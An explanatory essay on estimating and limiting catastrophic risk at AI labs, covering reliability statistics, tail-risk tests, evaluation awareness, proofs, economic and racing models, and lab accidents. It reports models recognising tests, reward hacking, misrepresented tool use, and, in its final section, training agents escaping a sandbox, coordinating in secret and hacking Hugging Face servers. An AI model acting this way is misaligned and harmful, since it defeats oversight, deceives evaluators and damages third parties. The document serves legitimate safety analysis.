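Of these industries, aviation gives the best evidence that a complex, tightly coupled technology can keep getting safer for half a century. But a lab whose yearly risk of catastrophe began at 1% and fell at aviation's pace of 7% a year would still face a total risk of about 13% over all future time. If the risk fell by 2% a year, the rate Rose and Sweeting found for reactors, the total would be 39%. To stay safe, a lab has to start with a yearly risk much lower than 1% or improve much faster than these industries did.

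An AI lab might improve faster than the older industries did, because it can run thousands of tests in a day and change every copy of a model at once. But those industries had two advantages that a lab may lack.

Older hazardous industries had many accidents that people survived and could study. Even airlines, which are very safe, had 51 accidents in 2025, and most killed nobody. American submarines had about 100 accidents a year in the period that The Day examined. Between 1990 and 1992, the NRC received more than 6,600 reports of American nuclear plants not operating as designed. The worst accidents also led to specific improvements. As Wheatley and colleagues recount, the 1957 fire at Windscale in England helped establish the practice of putting several barriers around radioactive material, and the Three Mile Island accident led plants to install full simulators of their control rooms.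 Even aviation learns from its accidents imperfectly. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023.

AI labs have plenty of small failures to study, but these may not resemble the ones that could cause a catastrophe. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden failures, which they discover only when they need the failed part. A flat tire is evident while a car is moving, but a flat spare can go unnoticed for years. People can fix evident failures and learn from them. The engineer worries that training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If a lab finds that a model deceives its testers and trains it until it passes the test, the model may have become honest, or it may have become better at deception. In the second case, the lab records fewer incidents while the risk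 rises, which is less likely to happen with a physical fault such as a cracked pipe.

The other advantage was that the technology changed slowly. An airline flies the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one crash applies to thousands of other aircraft. New designs are often more dangerous. *Thresher* was the first submarine of the Navy's most advanced class, the East German reactor Greifswald 5 partly melted soon after it entered service, and the shuttle's earliest flights were probably its most dangerous.

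A frontier lab is always at this early stage. Suppose each new model carries a 1% risk in its first year, and the risk halves with each year of experience. A lab that keeps each model for five years has an average yearly risk of about 0.4%. A lab that replaces its model every year, and cannot apply what it learned to the next one, stays at 1%. Frequent replacement would be keeping its risk at that level, even though its record would look like an irreducible floor. The lab could lower the risk by releasing new models less often, or by finding safety methods that still work when the model changes.

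## What tests, clean records and proofs can establish

If five AI labs operated for ten years without a catastrophe, those 50 clean lab-years would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. There are limits to how low anyone can show the risk to be, even if the risk itself could be reduced without limit.

### The rule of three

If the hazard rate is p per lab-year, the chance of n clean lab-years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject a rate that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is therefore the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

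p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a lab's annual risk of catastrophe is about three divided by the number of lab-years without one. After 50 clean lab-years, the bound is about 6%, a rate at which five labs would have a catastrophe every three or four years on average. Those five labs would need 300 clean lab-years, or 60 calendar years, to show that the risk is below 1%, and 30,000 lab-years, or 6,000 calendar years, to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

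| True yearly risk per lab | Chance of 50 clean lab-years |
|---|---|
| 6% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% |

A clean record is the most likely outcome at each of the three lower rates, so it does little to distinguish between them, even though they differ a hundredfold.

Even the 6% bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the lab-years are independent and the risk is constant. If all five labs had the same weaknesses, their 50 lab-years might provide little more evidence than ten independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 26%. The record of past models is also evidence about the next model only to the extent that it resembles them.

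In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn against using an upper bound as a best estimate. In their main example, an established X-ray dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the old dye's rate. But doctors have reason to expect the two dyes to be similar. Starting from that expectation, Winkler and colleagues put the 95% upper limit at 0.11% and their average estimate at 0.022%.

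AI labs have no equivalent of the established dye for comparison, so estimates of their risk depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. Suppose three people start with average estimates of 10%, 1% and 0.01% a year. Under one common way of representing such beliefs, 50 lab-years without an accident would lower the first estimate to 1.7% and the second to 0.67%, and leave the third almost unchanged. The record would greatly reduce the highest estimate but would not settle the disagreement between the other two people.

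Overestimating an error rate to be cautious can also lead people to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. If the false-alarm rate was at the rule of three's upper bound, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. At the rate that Winkler and colleagues thought most reasonable, it was 5.3%. A lab that cautiously overestimates how often its monitors raise false alarms will be too quick to dismiss a real alarm.

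### Testing software for rare failures

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free running would justify such a claim. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

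t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of 1,000 more is 50%. To predict a billion more clean hours with 50% confidence, an observer must already have seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. For an AI lab with ten clean years, the formula gives a 50% chance of ten more and a 25% chance of thirty more. Few people would accept a forecast this bleak, but a more optimistic one has to rest on other evidence about the lab.

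Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years on average for it to fail. If they ran 10,000 copies side by side, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

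A lab can copy a model far more cheaply than an aircraft maker could copy a flight computer in 1993. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used an evaluation size of one million to test language models on variations of school math problems. Some models made no mistakes on some types of problem, which put their failure rate on those types below about 5 in a million. The bound is 5 rather than 3 because the paper used a stricter confidence level. This is an impressive result for math problems, whose answers a computer can check.

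When computing is cheap, whether the tests can be trusted becomes more important than how many there are. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing, but also had to trust the test equipment and whatever judged the results. A million clean tests prove little if the judge misses the failure that matters. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and changes as evidence accumulates.

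Testing also finds faults to fix, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that often cause failures tend to appear early, and those that remain cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. The command system's failure rate was still falling, so these data do not show a floor. But on the same trend, halving the failure rate would require almost quadrupling the total testing time.

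Every repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failures. This is a serious problem for a lab that retrains a model whenever the model misbehaves, because retraining can change how it behaves in situations the lab has already tested.

### When the risk analysis itself may be wrong

A lab could try to calculate its risk instead of waiting for a long record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

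P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1% if it did. The possible flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, which brings the total to about eleven in a million. If the analysts refined their calculation and got one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million. To lower it much further, they would have to make a flaw less likely or less dangerous.

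A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. The chance of a fatal flaw lies between the retraction rate and the 11%, because many flawed papers are never retracted and many statistical errors don't change a paper's conclusion.

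Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate already close to zero can rise far more than it can fall, in reply to the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also reject the objection that the situation is hopeless because every argument might be flawed, since a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the added risk in the example falls to one in 100 million. As with safeguards, this holds only if the arguments are independent. If 5% of the flaws came from an assumption that both arguments share, the added risk would be about one in two million.

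According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of a physical theory, so any remaining risk came almost entirely from the chance that the reasoning was wrong.

Physicists knew which disaster to analyze, but Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that AI risk analysts cannot list all the events to which they would need to assign probabilities. An analyst who adds up the risks of twenty scenarios leaves out the twenty-first, so the total may be low because the list is short. Carpenter and colleagues recommend that one group keep inventing detailed scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. This should reduce the number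 of omitted scenarios, though nobody can tell how many remain.

The possibility of a flaw limits how low a risk anyone can credibly claim, but not how low the risk can be.

### Predicting rare behavior from small tests

Models answer billions of queries a day, far more than any lab can test. Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate how often models show behavior too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

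The simplest improvement is to ask the same question many times, since a model can give a different answer each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. Over 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

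To avoid collecting a very large number of answers, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer is given one hundredth of the weight. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

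*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into stages. If 1 in 10 prompts passes a first threshold of severity, 1 in 10 of those passes a second, and 1 in 10 of those passes a third, then a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three, although no single stage has a probability below 1 in 10. The researchers used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Their prompts were artificial strings of text, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

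In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest prompts in a test to predict what would happen with many more prompts. They measure the probability p that each prompt elicits the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). If the distribution of scores has a common kind of tail, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so a test of 1,000 prompts can yield a forecast for 100,000.

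One study used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt in 34% of tests, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts are useful, but they rely on ten data points and the assumption that a straight-line trend continues. A lab that extended the trend to a one-in-a-trillion event would have no data to check it against.

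OpenAI has checked its forecasts of model misbehavior against what models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

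The worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can probably fix. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

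The method cannot measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. Old conversations may also never give the model an opportunity to use new abilities. OpenAI therefore still recommends tests designed to provoke rare and severe failures.

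### Models that recognize tests

Tests designed to provoke failures are often easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the tests it recognizes don't show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Suppose it passes 10,000 tests but recognizes 99% of them. Only the other 100 count as evidence, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3%, rather than the 0.03% it would give if all 10,000 counted. If the model recognizes every test, more tests of the same kind add no evidence.

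This is a worst case, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests of scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Evidence on whether such reasoning affects behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added or removed it. In one, the intervention changed how often models took covert actions, while in another it had at most a small effect on open models' answers. Models may also behave better in tests without writing down any suspicion, so reading their reasoning does not fully solve the problem.

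*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Models are less likely to recognize more realistic tests. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. But these simulations reuse ordinary conversations, and the situations that matter most for catastrophe are not ordinary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that test recognition may be unavoidable in high-stakes tasks. Labs probably do not yet use models for many such tasks, so a well-informed model given one has good reason to suspect a test.

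### Proof in place of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those no tester thought of and those the model treats as unobserved. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may guarantee that the probability of harm is low rather than zero.

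Some critics argue that computability theory, which studies what computers can and cannot solve, makes such guarantees impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect safety checker, which could determine for every program whether it will ever cause harm, would solve Turing's problem. For any program, someone could write a new one that runs the original in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful once the original stops. The new program is harmful exactly when the original stops, so checking it for harm would settle whether the original stops. Since no program can do that in every case, no perfect safety checker can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of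 argument to conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence.

The mathematics is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A lab needs answers only about the programs it runs, and can refuse to run any that its checker cannot decide. Engineers have proved important properties of a compiler and an operating-system kernel that were written with proof in mind. Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have a fixed amount, so the problem can in principle be solved for them, though usually far too slowly to be useful.

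None of these theorems gives a minimum probability of an accident, so they do not establish a structural floor. They do suggest that a lab running only what it can verify might have to give up its most capable models, because those models are opaque.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that, in practice, a proof may contain a mistake, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real system.

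Machine checking has greatly reduced the first weakness. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, and by 2026 AI systems could write machine-checked proofs of very difficult theorems. A lab can now attempt proofs that would once have taken specialists years. It doesn't have to trust the AI system that writes them, because the checker rejects any invalid step. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they need, because a misaligned system could supply a valid proof of a slightly weaker one.

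A better proof does not correct errors in the theory or model it starts from. Ord and colleagues calculate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying the probabilities that its background theory, its model of the situation and its calculations are each sound. If these are 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the argument has a 2.1% chance of a flaw. Perfect machine-checked calculations would lower that to 1.1%, and the remaining risk would come from the theory and the model.

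A search routine in the Java programming language shows how a description can fail. According to Ord and colleagues, the routine contained a bug for nine years that appeared only when it searched very large lists. A well-known textbook had proved the underlying algorithm correct, but the proof applied to whole numbers of unlimited size, and Java's had a maximum. The Mars Polar Lander had a similar problem because its software met a specification that overlooked the false signal from its legs.

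Bridge engineers allow for such gaps by making parts stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini note that software has no clear equivalent, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. There is also no good record of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false in practice, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of a flaw. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this data.

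A proof's usefulness to a lab therefore depends on what the lab can specify. The claim that an agent cannot write to files outside a particular folder is precise enough to prove, given assumptions about the hardware. Proving that the agent does no catastrophic harm to society would require a mathematical definition of harm and a model of how people, companies and governments respond to what the agent does. Proofs are most promising for the software that confines a model, where they could eliminate entire kinds of failure. But a proof that this software never opens a network connection would not rule out the model persuading an administrator to open one.

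## Economic models of safety spending and rising capability

Since nobody can measure a lab's risk of catastrophe directly, economists assume a formula that links risk to safety spending, then work out how much spending would be worthwhile. Whether the risk has a floor in their models often depends on the formula they choose.

### How much of the risk can money remove?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, treats advanced AI as a single risk of human extinction, about ten years away. If society spends x on reducing it, the risk is

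δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, α measures how effective the spending is, and φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove. The risk stays above (1 − φ)δ₀ however large x becomes, so the formula has a floor unless φ is 1.

Some of Jones's numbers come from data. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. Others are guesses. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and considers this conservative, since the median answer in a survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He supposes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. He also sets φ at 0.5, the middle of the possible range, without citing evidence. With δ₀ at 1%, this implies a floor of 0.5%.

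With these numbers, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even if it cares nothing for future generations. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19. The recommended share is so high because a 1% risk of losing a life worth $10 million is equivalent to losing $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

Solving Jones's equation for other values of φ, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

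| Share of risk that spending can remove (φ) | Floor | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | nothing | 1% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 100% | none | 23% | 0.2% |

The last row has no structural floor, but society still stops at a practical floor of 0.2%, because reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth.

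A higher floor also lowers the recommended spending, to zero when only a tenth of the risk is removable. This follows from Jones's assumption that society will develop AI in any case, so the only choice is how much to spend on safety. A government that could also stop development might do so if the floor were high.

Jones tests how much the guesses matter by drawing the main parameters at random 10 million times, with φ anywhere from 0 to 1. The optimal level of safety spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the draws, but zero in a third. The case for spending a lot on safety therefore holds for most guesses about φ, but the exercise provides no evidence about the true value of φ.

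### Why faster progress might lower total risk

Jones's model covers one decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider all of future time and let technology keep adding danger as it advances. With simpler letters for the constants, their hazard rate is

δ = cAᵃxᵇ

The variable A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume. The variable x is the share of this that they do consume, giving up the rest for safety, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how fast danger rises with technology, and b measures how fast giving up consumption reduces it.

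In the paper's simulation, a is 1 and b is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate. If people then keep their consumption at its old level and devote the entire gain to safety, x halves, which divides the hazard rate by four, so overall it falls by half. This works only if b is greater than a. Otherwise a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is greater, which rules out a structural floor like the one Jones assumed.

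Society still has to be willing to make the sacrifice. That depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter called γ:

- If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, and civilization has some chance of surviving indefinitely.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1 divided by time, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite.
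- If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero, even though society could afford to lower it further.

In the last case, people's preferences alone create a practical floor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. In their simulation, today's hazard rate of 0.1% a year rises for about 25 more years and then declines, at a long-run rate of only 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. This is not a forecast, because they chose some of the parameters to make a graph easier to read.

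Faster progress lowers total risk in this model because civilization spends fewer years at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people sacrifice more for safety. A sudden jump that skipped the next ten years of the simulation would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation would keep the hazard rate above zero forever, so a catastrophe would be certain eventually.

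2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, concludes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Their model does not support such a broad claim, and they give several of the reasons themselves.

Their result applies to speeding up all technologies equally, including those that improve safety, so it doesn't cover a lab that speeds up only its models' capabilities. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard rate after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If technology grows like the square root of time, cumulative risk is finite. If it grows like time to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite, so the faster progress makes catastrophe certain.

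The result is also weaker for transitional risk, which comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. If running two experiments at once is exactly twice as risky as running one, speed doesn't change the total risk, leaving aside any change in safety policy. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles, even though the risky period is half as long. This objection applies directly to AI labs, where much of the danger may come from training new models.

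Finally, the paper assumes that policymakers balance safety against consumption optimally. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. In that case, wealth alone would not bring the hazard rate down.

The argument against permanent stagnation is sound as long as existing technology carries some risk, but it is little help in deciding whether a lab should take an extra year before training its next model.

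### The moving target

A lab's yearly risk can stay level or rise while its safety work improves, even if there is no structural floor. Suppose that, without better safeguards, each year's new models would be twice as dangerous as the previous year's, but each year's safety research halves the danger of every later model. The yearly risk then stays constant. An outside observer who saw growing effort and constant risk might conclude that the lab had reached a floor. But if the lab spent one year on safety research without training a stronger model, its risk would halve.

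In the abstract of an earlier version of the growth paper, Aschenbrenner had already warned that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to prevent if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

Gan gives a numerical example based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the 18 months after AI fully automates software engineering. Each month, safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, so by the end the hazard is about a fifth of what it would have been without that research. But the hazard without safety research grows more than a thousandfold over the same period, so the actual hazard still rises about 250-fold. The chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75%. Gan fitted the model to that judgment, so the example illustrates it but isn't evidence for it. Other forecasters and surveys that Gan cites give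 figures between 5% and 25% for broadly similar outcomes.

In this scenario, a lab that raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 100%, a twentyfold increase, would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

Safety is a moving target only if danger grows at least as fast as protection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers other ways the hazard rate could change if nothing were done to reduce the risk. In one, it rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds only a fixed amount of hazard each year. In another, it approaches a maximum. In both cases, safety research that halved the hazard every year would eventually drive it toward zero. No one has data showing which function is right for AI.

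There is better evidence on how fast capabilities are growing. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

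The exact figure is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

METR measured the growth of capabilities, not of danger. If capabilities advance faster, the effect on risk depends on whether safety research speeds up too. In the earlier example, if capabilities start to advance twice as fast and safety research does not, danger quadruples each year while research halves the resulting risk. A yearly risk of 0.1% then doubles every year and reaches 3.2% after five years. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the risk stays at 0.1%.

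Gan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current models have made safety research much more productive. This is plausible for work that a computer can check, such as proofs about the software that confines a model. It is less clear for research into whether a model is deceiving its testers, where nobody has a reliable answer to check against.

### How racing keeps risk up

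Competition can also keep a lab's accident risk above the level it could reach without rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a well-known model of a race between labs in 2016.

Suppose two labs compete to build a powerful AI system. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system would not cause a catastrophe. Each unit of safety a lab adds reduces its capability by one unit, and the lab with more capability left wins. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0.5, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. One lab starts with a capability lead of 0.3.

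Without a rival, the leader would choose a safety level of 1, which carries no risk of catastrophe. But a rival could then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7, and would do so because a nearly 70% chance of a payoff of 1 is better than a certain payoff of 0.5. The leader can stay ahead only by choosing 0.6 or less. If it chooses 0.6, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to overtake, and a 30% chance of 1 is no better than a 60% chance of 0.5. The leader therefore wins with a 40% risk of catastrophe.

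The 40% risk is not a structural floor. The leader could choose full safety and still win if it were 0.5 ahead, or if better methods halved the capability it gives up for safety. The risk would also disappear if both labs agreed to full safety and could verify each other's compliance.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft paper with two race models, reaches similar conclusions. Racing teams may invest less in safety than is best for society, but trust between them and a large lead both help. A team far enough ahead may be able to choose the socially best level of safety and still win. Currie also finds that if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually stop racing, which partly answers the objection that fear of rivals persists at any level of wealth. Even so, the outcome is often worse than it could be.

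Nobody has fitted these models to real labs, and a lab's managers may care about safety more or less than the payoffs imply.

### Proposals to slow the race

A rule that applies to every lab could give safety work time to catch up without costing any one lab its position. Gan describes four options from the AI Futures Project:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, such as 70% and 25%;
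- a delay, such as nine months, before labs can use a new model for their own AI research;
- a cap on each company's existential risk, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators inside labs. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow development at the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit on self-improvement internally. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never precisely zero. Amodei runs a frontier lab, and his argument for this view is general rather than numerical.

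The benefit of a pause depends on what labs do during it. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause with all computing power serving customers would cut the hazard posed by later models to about 60% of what it would have been without a pause. If labs instead moved the computing power used for capability research to safety research, the hazard would fall to about 11%.

Gan also examines a plan in which labs spend a year entirely on safety research, then repeat their original development path a year late. Because computing power keeps growing, they would need only an eighth of it, instead of half, to match the original pace, and could put the rest into safety. The risk of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research were about 30% less productive than Gan's central assumption. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

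Safety research may be even less productive than that. Gan combines a risk cap with a one-year limit on delay, because a rival might catch up in about a year if the leader stopped. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, bringing it under the cap would take at least 17 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the limit on delay.

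A risk cap is also hard to enforce. By the rule of three, regulators would need 300 lab-months (25 lab-years) without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the monthly risk is below 1%. They can much more easily observe how a lab allocates its computing power, but the same allocation could be safe or dangerous depending on how well the research goes. Even a perfectly enforced 1% monthly cap would allow an 11% risk of catastrophe per company each year, or about 30% for three companies with independent risks.

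The main political objection is that some developers would not slow down. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Gan assumes that labs obey the rules and models the rival only as a deadline. Amodei's milder proposals have also met resistance outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

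Another reason not to pause too early is that safety researchers may learn more from advanced models than from today's, so each month of a later pause could be more productive. But a late pause cannot undo the risk labs have already taken, and in Gan's scenario three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. A regulator who waited for the most useful models might have only a few weeks to act.

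## Accidents at AI labs so far

Economists have to assume a hazard rate in their models, but AI labs now have real accidents to learn from. The best-documented ones, none of them catastrophic, came to light in 2026, and most happened during tests of how well AI agents can hack.

In an early, harmless example from about ten years ago, an agent trained to play a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main cause of the company's most serious accident.

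### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking in its products. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents could install software from an internal package store, which had its own connection to the internet.

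The problems began two months earlier, during training. On May 12, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By May 26, agents were also using the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant the messages were.

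On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents overloaded the store until it stopped working. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7.

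By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and another route to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used previously unknown flaws and login credentials that people had left exposed online to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several clusters of computers. They also copied private data and code.

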